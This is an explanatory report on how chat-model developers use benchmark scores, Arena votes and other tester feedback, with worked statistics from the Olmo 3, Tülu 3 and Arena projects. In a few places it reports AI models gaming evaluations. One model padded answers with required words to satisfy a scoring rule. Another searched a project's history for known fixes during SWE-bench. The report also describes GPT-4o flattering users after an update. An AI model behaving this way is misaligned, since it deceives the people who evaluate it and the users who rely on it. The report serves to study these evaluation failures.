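# Benchmark scores and outside testers' feedback in chat model development

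## How chat models are built and who tests them

A chat model is a large language model (a program that produces text piece by piece) that its developer has trained to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on such models. Developers often change the model behind a product. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the first year after its May 2024 launch in ChatGPT, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each time, OpenAI had to decide whether the new version was better than the one it would replace.

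Developers evaluate chat models using benchmark scores and feedback from outside testers. Benchmarks are fixed sets of prompts with an automatic scoring rule. Outside testers are people who do not work for the developer but try a model and have their reactions recorded as written comments, votes or patterns of use. The two kinds of evidence often support different conclusions about the same model, partly because they become available at different stages of development.

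### One development cycle

Most companies describe their process only in outline. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes its models along with the training data, code and intermediate versions, so its Olmo 3 family offers an unusually complete record. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that their larger reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors.

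About 47 of those days went into the base model. Training adjusts this model to predict the next fragment of text, using trillions of fragments from web pages, academic papers and code. The resulting model can draw on a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

The other nine days or so went into post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers, about 2.25 million of them in this case. To choose the mix, the team took a base of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time, trained a model on each combination and ran the benchmarks. Most additions lowered at least one score. Everyday chat logs raised the score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark,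 from 19.0 to 38.5, but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 28.7.

Developers also have to choose training settings, above all the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Ettinger and colleagues trained with four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, then spent roughly 12 more evaluating and merging the results. Runs like these produce several checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, and the team has to choose between them. Ettinger and colleagues shortlisted checkpoints by benchmark score, put a series of "vibe-test" questions to each candidate, and merged two of them into one.

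The next step is preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. People can choose which answer is better. For the Olmo 3 reasoning model, the team took a shortcut, pairing a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's and treating the strong model's answer as the better one.

The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics, the program compares the result with a known solution, and for code, it runs tests. Open-ended chat has no answer key, so another language model assigns a score between 0 and 1. Developers can also train on people's reactions at this step. OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT this way, so users' opinions may already have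 shaped a model before anyone asks users to evaluate it.

Development can continue after a model is released. The Olmo 3 team, for example, extended its best reinforcement learning run by 21 days and published the result as Olmo 3.1. The model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and its score on a 2025 mathematics contest rose from 72.5 to 78.1. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1. It is hard to tell from these scores whether someone chatting with the model would consider it an improvement.

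Companies also use conversations with one version of a commercial chat model to help train the next. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After launch, the team filtered the logged conversations with each version, asked annotators to rank alternative answers, and trained a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. They then used the reward model to guide the next version's training. Meta tuned this product for engagement, so the results may not apply to an assistant that people use for work.

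A developer needs evidence at four points in such a cycle: the data mix, the training settings, the choice of checkpoint and the launch. In the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Nathan Lambert tells students that benchmark numbers drive every training decision, including which checkpoint ships, and that human comparisons are still used for what benchmarks cannot measure. The first claim is slightly too strong for Olmo 3, which Lambert helped to build, because the vibe-test questions also counted there. The general pattern still makes sense, because developers choose data and settings repeatedly and need each answer within hours, but they launch each version only once and can wait a week for people's reactions.

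### Benchmarks, LLM judges and playgrounds

A benchmark's scoring rule can be very simple. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, counts correct answers. HumanEval runs the programs a model writes and checks whether they work. IFEval automatically checks whether an answer followed instructions about its form.

Rules like these don't work for a travel article, where many different answers would be good. For such tasks, developers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use one. The judge can pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or grade an answer using a reference solution. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single scores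 scale better but may miss small differences. The paper's benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 can grade the answers on a scale of ten. Although the judge stands in for human taste, the result is still a benchmark score because the prompts are fixed and no person takes part.

A playground is a public web page where anyone can chat with a model and leave feedback. Visitors choose their own prompts, and their opinion is the only scoring rule.

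### Who tries a model, and when

The earliest reactions to a model come from the developer's own staff. In hands-on testing, often called a "vibe check", people hold open-ended conversations with a model to see how it behaves. At OpenAI, experienced model designers spend significant time with each candidate before launch, looking for problems that benchmarks and live tests might miss. They know which model they are testing and what the company wants it to be like. Because they are a small group of insiders, their judgement is a third source of evidence, separate from benchmarks and outside testers.

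Meta adds paid annotators at this stage. They chat with the old and new versions at the same time and compare the two answers at every turn. The system then picks one answer at random to continue the conversation, so the history favours neither version.

Voters in blind comparisons may be the first members of the public to use a model. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the best-known site for this, a visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models picked by the site. The visitor can vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). A model's reputation therefore cannot sway the voter. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets developers enter unreleased models under anonymous labels, including several variants of the same model.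 Arena collects at least 1,000 votes, unless the developer withdraws the model first, and then shares the results privately with the developer. It also gives developers conversation data. Arena uses the votes to calculate a Bradley–Terry rating, a score fitted so that the difference between two models' scores predicts which one wins.

Invited early-access customers are mostly companies that build products on the model, and they get access days or weeks before everyone else. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) follows four of them through the days before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The legal software company Harvey ran its own benchmark of legal work and asked experienced lawyers to try the model. An engineer at Shopify used it to translate a large code library from one programming language to another. At bolt.new, which makes a tool for building apps, team members kept their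 early impressions to themselves to avoid biasing each other. Anthropic says such reports influence the version it releases. The piece is promotional and mostly quotes glowing reactions, so it is better evidence of how the testing works than of what the testers thought.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that testing with a small early-access group is standard practice across the industry. OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* describes a similar preview in 2026, limited to selected organisations, with no public application and no access through ChatGPT. Participants send feedback to their OpenAI account representative. These testers try the model on demanding, realistic work, but as business customers they may never see how it talks to someone who is lonely or upset.

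Opt-in alpha users volunteer to try a version of a model before launch. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it planned to add an opt-in alpha phase for some updates, to hear from users who wanted to give direct feedback. Volunteers know they are using an unfinished model, and they are probably more interested in the technology than the average user.

In an A/B test, the developer gives the new model to a random share of live users, who have not volunteered, and compares their behaviour with that of the rest. OpenAI runs a small test of this kind once a candidate model has passed its safety checks, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. Nie and colleagues typically gave 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one for seven days. They used two measures that don't require users to express an opinion: breadth, which is how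 regularly people engaged at all, and depth, which is how much those who engaged used the product.

Playground visitors can test a model at any stage, depending on when the developer puts it on the page. Olmo 3 had a public demo alongside the released models. Playground feedback comes with an unusual amount of context. According to *Feedback*, Google's policy for its AI Studio, a rating there includes the whole conversation, any uploaded files, the model's settings and any written comment. A developer can go back to the exact exchange that annoyed someone, which isn't possible with an average from an A/B test.

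### Why developers want both

Benchmarks are fast and repeatable. Every checkpoint gets the same questions, so if a coding score falls after the data changes, that change may be the cause. Benchmarks are also relatively cheap, but the expense can still be large. Ettinger and colleagues spent between 10 and 20% of their computing budget on evaluation while developing the smaller Olmo 3 model, and Lambert cites a cost of more than $100,000 to run a modern suite in depth when models must carry out long tasks with tools.

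Benchmarks don't include users' own questions or judge answers as a whole. This became obvious with the first wave of chat models. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues observed that people strongly preferred chat-tuned models to their base models, while conventional benchmarks such as MMLU barely distinguished between the two. They compared LLaMA-13B, a base model, with Vicuna-13B, a chat model made from it. Both could answer an MMLU question about what happens to the money supply when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. The researchers then asked a follow-up of a kind MMLU doesn't include, requesting three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA mostly repeated that the money supply would increase, while Vicuna explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment.

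The same pattern holds for the smaller models. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 good conversations raised its MMLU score only from 35.2 to 37.3, but its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95. GPT-4 graded the MT-Bench answers instead of people, but it agreed with human experts on 85% of non-tied votes in the same study, so it was a reasonable proxy for a difference this large.

People no longer need a public vote to tell a base model from a chat model. The harder task now is making finer distinctions between models. Lambert notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released in the same week of February 2026, had almost equal headline scores, and that people had to use the models to see the difference.

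People's reactions also have weaknesses. Collecting a thousand votes or a week of live traffic takes far too long for comparing four learning rates. Results are hard to repeat because the public and its questions change from month to month. People may also like an answer without having checked it.

### Three meanings of "gap"

The gap between benchmarks and testers can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

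Benchmarks can rank the same models differently. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 on MMLU, ahead of the 37.3 scored by a version of Vicuna-7B trained on 3,000 conversations. But on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades the answers in place of human voters, LLaMA-13B scored 2.61 and the same Vicuna model scored 5.95.

Automatic scores can also improve from one version of a model to the next while results with users get worse. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored the answers of version 12 of Meta's social chat model higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. But in the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted to the reward model, pushing the chat model towards answers that the reward model could not score reliably. On prompts from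 internal testers, however, the reward model scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time, so not every automatic measure was wrong.

A fault can show up in benchmark scores but not in people's feedback, or the other way around. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well on the company's benchmarks but turned out to flatter people once it was in wide use. Conversely, a reader may like a fluent answer that contains a wrong figure, which a mathematics benchmark would mark as an error.

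These distinctions limit what we can conclude from any single statistic. If benchmark scores and votes correlate closely across fifty models of very different quality, they rank those models in much the same order. But they may still rank two neighbouring checkpoints differently, because the true difference between the checkpoints can be smaller than the noise in either measure. A fault that affects one conversation in a thousand will also hardly change the correlation.

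## How automated benchmarks steer training

A team that chooses between checkpoints by benchmark score needs to know how much of the score comes from the model. The wording of the prompts, the software that runs the model and the rules for reading its answers all affect the score. Lambert therefore describes a score as a property of the whole system, of which the model is only one part.

### From prompt to score

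A benchmark run starts with a prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each question. For a base model, the template has to include worked examples, because the model only continues patterns. A chat model can answer without examples, and Lambert says evaluators generally switched to prompts without them in early 2025.

The prompt template can change which model scores higher. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier family of chat models from the Allen Institute, compares two templates for DeepMind Mathematics, a set of maths problems. One template gave solved examples in the style used for base models. The other explained the task and the answer format and let the model reason before answering. With solved examples, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 21.2 and a Llama model trained with an older Tülu recipe scored 21.7. With the explanation, Qwen's score rose to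 54.7 and the Llama model's fell to 13.6. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, were less sensitive, and changing the template moved none of nine models by more than 3.2 points.

Many chat models also receive a system prompt, standing instructions placed before the user's message. Essential AI recommends one for its Rnj-1 model to stop it from writing unwanted code. Ettinger and colleagues used that prompt and still measured a score of 16.1 on a 2025 mathematics contest, while Essential AI had reported 43.3. They attributed the gap to their own software, which doesn't run code during chat tasks, and left the model out of their comparison.

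The model then writes its answer one token (a fragment of text) at a time. A setting called temperature controls how random each choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. Reasoning models usually score best above zero, and Qwen's documentation warns users against setting it to zero. Ettinger and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model and cut answers off at 32,768 tokens. They acknowledge that some competitors would probably have done better with a higher limit.

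The number of attempts matters too. Coding benchmarks often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. To estimate it, the evaluator collects n attempts, counts the c that succeed, and calculates

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are failures. A model that solves a problem in 4 of 20 attempts has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@10 of about 96%. The Tülu 3 results for HumanEval+, a coding benchmark, are pass@10 and the Olmo 3 results are pass@1, so nobody should compare them directly.

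Faults in the software that runs a model can look like faults in the model. Lambert cites three bugs in vLLM, a popular program for serving models, that kept the Chinese model Kimi K2's tool-call success rate below 20%. Fixing them raised it to 99.9% with no change to the model. Time limits on long tasks have a similar effect. GPT-5.2 gained 6 to 15 points on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, when evaluators allowed three to five times as long.

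To score a model's response, a program has to find the final answer in the text. Lambert and colleagues found that models often ignored the format that MATH, a set of competition problems, expects, so their software looked for the answer in three ways. This sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points. A developer who trains a model to write "The answer is 42" in the expected place can get the same improvement without teaching it any mathematics.

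Marking can be strict or lenient. IFEval has a loose score that, for example, ignores an extra opening line before the answer. The evaluator also chooses how to average the marks. Averaging across MMLU's subjects gives each subject the same weight, while averaging across questions gives more weight to subjects with more questions.

A team can still compare two checkpoints fairly if it keeps every setting the same. Comparisons between companies are much less reliable, because each company tunes its own setup and rarely publishes all of it.

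### Choosing data and checkpoints by score

Benchmarks influence a model long before anyone can chat with it. To choose the mix of web pages, papers and code for the Olmo 3 base model, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, each on a different mix. Models this small guess at random on many benchmarks, so counting correct answers would have told the team very little. Instead, the team measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answer:

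bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes.

A lower value is better, and it can improve well before a model starts answering questions correctly. The team then fitted a regression to predict each task's result from the data mix, and searched for the mix with the best predicted average.

To decide which benchmarks to average together, they used 23,000 scores from 70 models to group benchmarks that ranked models similarly, then made some adjustments by hand. This let them judge a change in the data by its effect on, say, coding as a whole. They dropped benchmarks that were too noisy to guide decisions. One was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, on which models kept switching between answering mostly yes and mostly no.

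A team that makes hundreds of choices using the same benchmark suite will end up with a model fitted to that suite. Lambert and colleagues tried to measure this effect in the Tülu 3 project by using 12 benchmarks to guide development and keeping seven unseen ones to check the results. Each unseen benchmark tested a skill that the development set also covered. In mathematics, for example, they developed on MATH and checked on DeepMind Mathematics.

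The split between development and unseen benchmarks showed which improvements carried over. Removing the mathematics data from supervised fine-tuning lowered the MATH score from 31.5 to 23.5 and the score on the unseen DeepMind Mathematics benchmark from 32.3 to 23.3, so the benefit of that data generalized. Another set of training data, made up of synthetic prompts, included about 30,000 written around the 25 types of instruction in IFEval. Removing this set lowered the IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6 but slightly raised the score on an unseen test of the same skill, from 17.6 to 18.0.

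Even the mathematics results showed some overfitting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. The trained models kept using LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics, where it disrupted their reasoning and caused the program that read their answers to fail.

Ettinger and colleagues did the same for the Olmo 3 base model, holding out four benchmarks that they did not run until release. Their suite for the chat models covered mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge, chat and safety, with IFBench as the unseen counterpart to IFEval. Commercial developers are harder to assess. Lambert says the big labs optimise for around 50 prioritised evaluations and publish results for some of them, without disclosing which public benchmarks they held out.

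### Training on checkable instructions

IFEval and IFBench are the clearest examples of what can go wrong when a benchmark steers training. IFEval's 541 prompts include requirements that a program can check, such as a maximum number of sentences. Developers can use the same checking programs to give rewards during reinforcement learning, so it is easy to train directly for the test.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether models' skill at following verifiable instructions carries over to new requirements. It has 300 prompts and 58 new types of requirement, such as using two statements for every question. At the time, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. In the Olmo 3 team's tests, Qwen 3 32B scored 86.5 on IFEval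 and 37.3 on IFBench.

Overfitting doesn't explain the whole gap, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult requirements. The Tülu 3 experiment is better evidence of overfitting, since it changed the training data and kept both tests fixed. Models can also learn the general skill. Olmo 3.1 made its large gain on IFBench by training on IFEval's requirement types and a separate set of 29 that do not appear in IFBench.

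Training a model to meet checkable requirements can make its ordinary answers worse. Pyatkin and colleagues took a Tülu 3 model already trained with preference optimisation and rewarded it only for meeting such requirements. They then tested it on AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Version of the model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
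| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded for requirements only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewarded for requirements and overall quality | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The IFEval score rose by 11.1 points and the AlpacaEval score fell by 12.2, so averaging the two would have hidden almost all of the change. In one example, the prompt combined a word problem about a flower shop with a list of words to include, and the model filled its answer with repetitions of those words.

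To correct this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model that scored the answer as a whole. An answer that met a requirement earned an extra point if the reward model scored it above 7, roughly the average, and lost half a point otherwise. This restored most of the lost AlpacaEval score but erased most of the gain on IFBench.

Ettinger and colleagues saw the same trade-off with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. When they ran reinforcement learning on IFEval-type instructions alone, the model's IFEval score rose and its AlpacaEval score fell. They avoided this by mixing the instructions with mathematics, code and general chat, and having an LLM judge score the chat answers. The IFEval score reached a similar level and the AlpacaEval score stayed high. The model received lower rewards in each area than when it trained on that area alone, which suggests that the mixture gave it less opportunity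 to exploit any one scoring rule.

Reinforcement learning on mixed data did not solve the problem for every model. During this training, the final 7-billion-parameter model improved on both IFEval (75.9 to 88.2) and AlpacaEval (50.6 to 52.1). The 32-billion-parameter model improved on IFEval, from 80.6 to 89.0, but its AlpacaEval score dropped from 78.6 to 74.2. In the longer run that produced Olmo 3.1, the IFEval score rose to 93.8 while the AlpacaEval score kept falling.

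*LIFT* (2026) points out that IFBench's requirements apply to the whole answer, and proposes a benchmark that also covers an answer's content and requirements for particular parts of it. People often ask for changes to one part, such as a shorter introduction.

### How large a difference has to be

With every setting fixed, a score still depends on which questions happen to be in the benchmark. Suppose a model would answer a fraction p of all similar questions correctly. Its score on n independent questions then has a standard error of

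√(p(1 − p) / n),

and about 95% of the time the score will be within 1.96 standard errors of p.

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. For a model that scores 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 198), or about 3.5 percentage points, which gives a margin of about ±7 points. If the next checkpoint scores 63%, one run isn't enough to tell whether it is better.

Random variation in a model's answers adds more noise. Ettinger and colleagues ran each of 14 models three times on their suite. The standard deviation across runs averaged 1.48 points for GPQA, 1.24 for AlpacaEval, 0.88 for IFEval and 0.22 for MMLU. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run, so two GPQA runs of the same model on the same questions could easily differ by 3 points.

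Repeating the run and averaging the results reduces this second kind of noise. The Olmo 3 team gave models ten attempts at each problem in LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and 32 attempts at each problem in the AIME mathematics contest. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, and more attempts at them can't show how a model would do on other problems.

A better way to compare two checkpoints is to look at their answers question by question. Some questions are hard for both models and some are easy for both, and these tell us nothing about which model is better. Let b be the number of questions that only the new model gets right, and c the number that only the old one does. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

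√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose the old checkpoint gets 119 of the 198 questions right and the new one gets 125, a gain of 3 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions gives a margin of about ±9.6 points on the difference. If the checkpoints disagree on only 20 questions, with the new one right on 13 and the old one right on 7, comparing them question by question reduces the margin to about ±4.4 points. That is still too wide to confirm a 3-point gain, but a benchmark four times as long, with the same rate of disagreement, would reduce it to ±2.2.

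The paired method helps most when the models make similar mistakes, as two checkpoints from one training run usually do. It requires each model's answers to individual questions, which companies seldom publish with their headline scores. When only headline scores are available, Lambert's rule of thumb is to treat a gap of about one point between scores in two press releases as noise.

### Contamination

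Benchmark scores can also be misleading when the training data contains test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. A contaminated model can score well by remembering answers, and more test questions or repeated runs won't fix that.

The usual way to detect contamination is to search for runs of words shared by test questions and training data. Lambert and colleagues compared test questions with training prompts and marked every token in any eight-token sequence found in both. They counted a test question as a match if more than half of its tokens overlapped with a single training prompt, and they treated a training dataset as contaminated if it matched more than 2% of any benchmark. They removed every dataset contaminated with questions from the unseen benchmarks. For the development benchmarks, they removed the whole dataset if the model could do without it, and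 otherwise only the matching prompts.

Several popular public datasets overlapped with benchmarks. The team removed 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a mathematics dataset, because of overlap with MATH, and 3.5% of a coding dataset because of overlap with HumanEval. Scores dropped slightly after the cleaning, as expected if the overlap had been raising them.

Word matching can catch a mathematics problem with new numbers but will miss a thorough paraphrase. The team also tried comparing texts by meaning, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same topic. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues kept the same thresholds but, to reduce false alarms, ignored stock phrases and strings of mathematical symbols.

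Outsiders who can't see a model's training data have to look for indirect signs of contamination. One method is to change the numbers in well-known problems and check whether the score falls. Another sign came from reinforcement learning experiments in 2025, in which Qwen models improved on mathematics benchmarks even with random rewards. Lambert considers contamination the only explanation, since random rewards carry no information about the right answer. That may be an overstatement, because such training could also strengthen useful habits that a model already has.

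Models that can use a computer may find the answers during the test. SWE-bench tests whether they can fix real bugs in software projects, and a project's history sometimes contains the later fix. Lambert reports that one open model searched the history for the fix in 24% of its attempts. Cleaning the training data doesn't prevent this, so evaluators have to remove the answers from the test environment.

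### Saturation

A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the models being compared all score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. MATH had reached this point for Olmo 3 Think 32B, which scored 95.6 after supervised fine-tuning, 95.9 after preference optimisation, 96.1 after reinforcement learning and 96.2 after the extended run. A team that relied on MATH would have seen almost no reason to continue training, although the model's 2025 AIME score rose from 66.2 to 78.1 over the same stages.

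The practical maximum score on a benchmark is often below 100%, because some of the official answers are wrong. Lambert puts it at 90 to 95% for most benchmarks. Errors are a bigger problem with harder questions, since fewer people can check the answers. One question in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection written by experts, asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, a synthetic element that is probably a solid at room temperature. Near the maximum, a higher score may only mean that a model's answers match more of the incorrect official ones.

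Developers replace easy benchmarks with harder ones. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was in the Tülu 3 development suite but not in the one for the Olmo 3 chat models. Tülu 3's developers kept GPQA and the exam-question collection AGIEval unseen during development, but a year later the Olmo 3 team used both to compare training data.

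## How playground feedback becomes a measurement

Votes don't become saturated the way benchmarks do, because people can keep preferring one good answer to another. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk on Arena's data, Gostev (2026) lists this as one advantage of asking users. To turn people's reactions into a score, a developer has to decide which reactions to count, how to combine them, and how far to trust a few hundred of them.

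### Four forms of feedback

Suppose a playground visitor asks for help with a letter to a landlord and dislikes the answer. The visitor might click thumbs down, write a comment, rephrase the request or close the page. On a site with blind comparisons, the visitor could vote for the other model's answer instead.

A thumbs-down shows that someone disliked an answer, but not whether the answer was wrong, too long or rude, or whether another model would have done better. Thumbs are also rare, even among people who use a model for work. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyzed nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and left at least one rating in 2% of conversations.

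A blind vote compares two answers to the same prompt, so a hard question doesn't count against either model. But a vote for one answer doesn't mean it was good. Someone who asks for a joke may get two bad ones and choose the less bad. Arena lets voters choose "both are bad" in such cases. In battles between the top 25 models, Gostev found that the share of "both are bad" votes fell from 17–20% before reasoning models appeared to about 9% in the latest period. Visitors' questions and expectations also changed over those years, so the fall is only a rough measure of progress.

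Of the four, only a written comment includes a reason. The visitor can explain that the letter included an agreement to pay a disputed bill, and a developer can look for the same fault elsewhere. But comments take effort to write, and someone has to read and group them before counting them.

People also give feedback in their next message to the model. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of each follow-up message. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive, which is more than 13 times as much feedback as thumbs ratings provided. The classifier at first misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so the team had to separate these from the developer's own words. Two of the researchers then labelled 50 messages from each category by hand. The automatic label matched theirs for 85% of the negative messages and 69% of the positive ones.

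The amount of feedback in a set of chats depends on what researchers count as feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found 227 instances in 74 conversations, while earlier annotators had marked 107 in almost the same set.

Behaviour, such as retrying or leaving, can be observed for every user, including those who never express an opinion, but it is the hardest form of feedback to interpret. Someone who leaves after one answer may be satisfied or may have given up. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which trains a small model on users' reactions, treats some reactions as unclear, including silence, sarcasm, moving on without a word, and thanks for the effort rather than the result.

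Long conversations are also ambiguous, because users may keep going out of enthusiasm but often do so because they haven't yet got what they wanted. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted follow-up messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, into new requests, repeated requests, requests refined with feedback, and praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were refined requests. In the Google data, conversations with a negative tone averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive and four for neutral ones.

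A sensible measure of behaviour can still reward the wrong thing. Arena ranks models that carry out long tasks partly by how they respond to correction. Until September 2026, it measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user pointed it out, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Models therefore had more chances to pass if they made more mistakes, and they earned no credit for getting things right the first time. Arena now assesses every turn that it can judge.

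### From a blind comparison to a counted vote

When a visitor to Arena submits a prompt, the site chooses two models at random, though new and leading models can appear more often. Under Arena's policy, at least one model in each pair must be publicly available, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. After the visitor votes and sees the names, the site draws a new pair, even if the conversation continues.

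Only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the ranking. Arena's *FAQ* explains that visitors can also compare two named models of their choice, but that Arena uses those votes only for research. A third mode, for chatting with one chosen model, has no voting, but since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of these chats into blind battles partway through. In May it began counting those votes towards the ranking.

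The converted chats brought in longer and harder prompts, along with two new biases. Voters favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them when it calculates the ratings.

Next, Arena filters the votes. It caps the number of votes on each of the most common 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also discards conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering, for example by asking its name. These account for less than 4%. Since September 2025 it has also excluded people whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal, which it takes as a sign that they are choosing arbitrarily.

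A smaller project shows how many votes filtering can remove. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same base model, then invited the public to compare the results. They counted a vote only if the person had had time to read both answers, and ignored browsers that mostly failed this check. They also mixed in comparisons where one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 tests. Of 1,685 ordinary votes, 1,291 remained after filtering. The ratings used only 795 because the team left out comparisons in which the models could search the web.

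### From votes to ratings

A model's share of wins depends on which opponents it happened to face. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each model a rating R, so that the probability of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If A is rated 1,100 and B is rated 1,000, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, A's expected share of the votes is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 200-point lead would give A 76%, and equal ratings would give it 50%.

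A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose that A beats B in 64 of 100 battles, B beats C in 64 of 100, and A beats C in 60 of 100. The first two results suggest gaps of 100 points each, so A should beat C 76% of the time. No three ratings fit all of these results. The best fit puts A 57 points above B and C 57 points below it, which predicts that A beats B 58% of the time, B beats C 58% and A beats C 66%. A single scale can't represent C doing unusually well against A, perhaps because C is better at the kind of question A is weak on.

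Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so ratings from separate arenas aren't comparable unless some model took part in both. Huang and colleagues ran two rounds, and the best agent-trained model was rated 1,095 in the first and 1,061 in the second, after more training. It hadn't become worse, since its lead over a reference model that took part in both rounds grew from 1 point to 7.

Arena originally used Elo, a chess rating system that updates two players' ratings after each game. The operator chooses how far one result can move a rating, and Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) warns that rankings can depend on that choice. The Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter. Arena also gives less weight to battles involving models that appear often, so that a model isn't favoured or penalised for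 how often the site selected it. LMArena, as the company was then called, published its ranking code, and anyone can run it on the votes the company releases.

Ties also need a rule. Huang and colleagues counted both a tie and a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, so two useless answers affect the ratings the same way as two excellent ones. A team that wants to know whether its model is good enough, rather than better than another, has to report the "both are bad" votes separately.

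### Adjusting for style

People tend to vote for longer and more heavily formatted answers, so a rating partly reflects how a model lays out its text. Style control adds this to the calculation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, used four features: the answer's length in tokens, and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature f they calculated

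z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B).

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are almost the same length, and z is 0.02 in size. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens also differ by 20 tokens, but there z is 0.33. After rescaling the features so that their effects are comparable, the program fits the ratings and the style effects together:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = ln 10 × (R_A − R_B)/400 + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

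Each γ measures how strongly one feature influences votes. If every γ is zero, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Arena's published value for length in 2024 was 0.249. If models A and B have equal ratings and A's answer is longer by one standard deviation of z, the odds of a vote for A are e^0.249, or 1.28 to 1. A would then get 56% of the votes, the same as with a 43-point rating lead. The values for headers, lists and bold text were all below 0.04.

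The adjustment changed the ranking considerably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models at the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Style control assumes that longer answers aren't also better in ways its four features don't measure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false. Showing the steps of a calculation makes an answer longer and often more useful, so the adjustment may remove credit that the model deserves. They can't tell from their data whether voters prefer length itself or the usefulness that comes with it, because nobody assigned answer lengths at random. They proposed randomised trials to find out.

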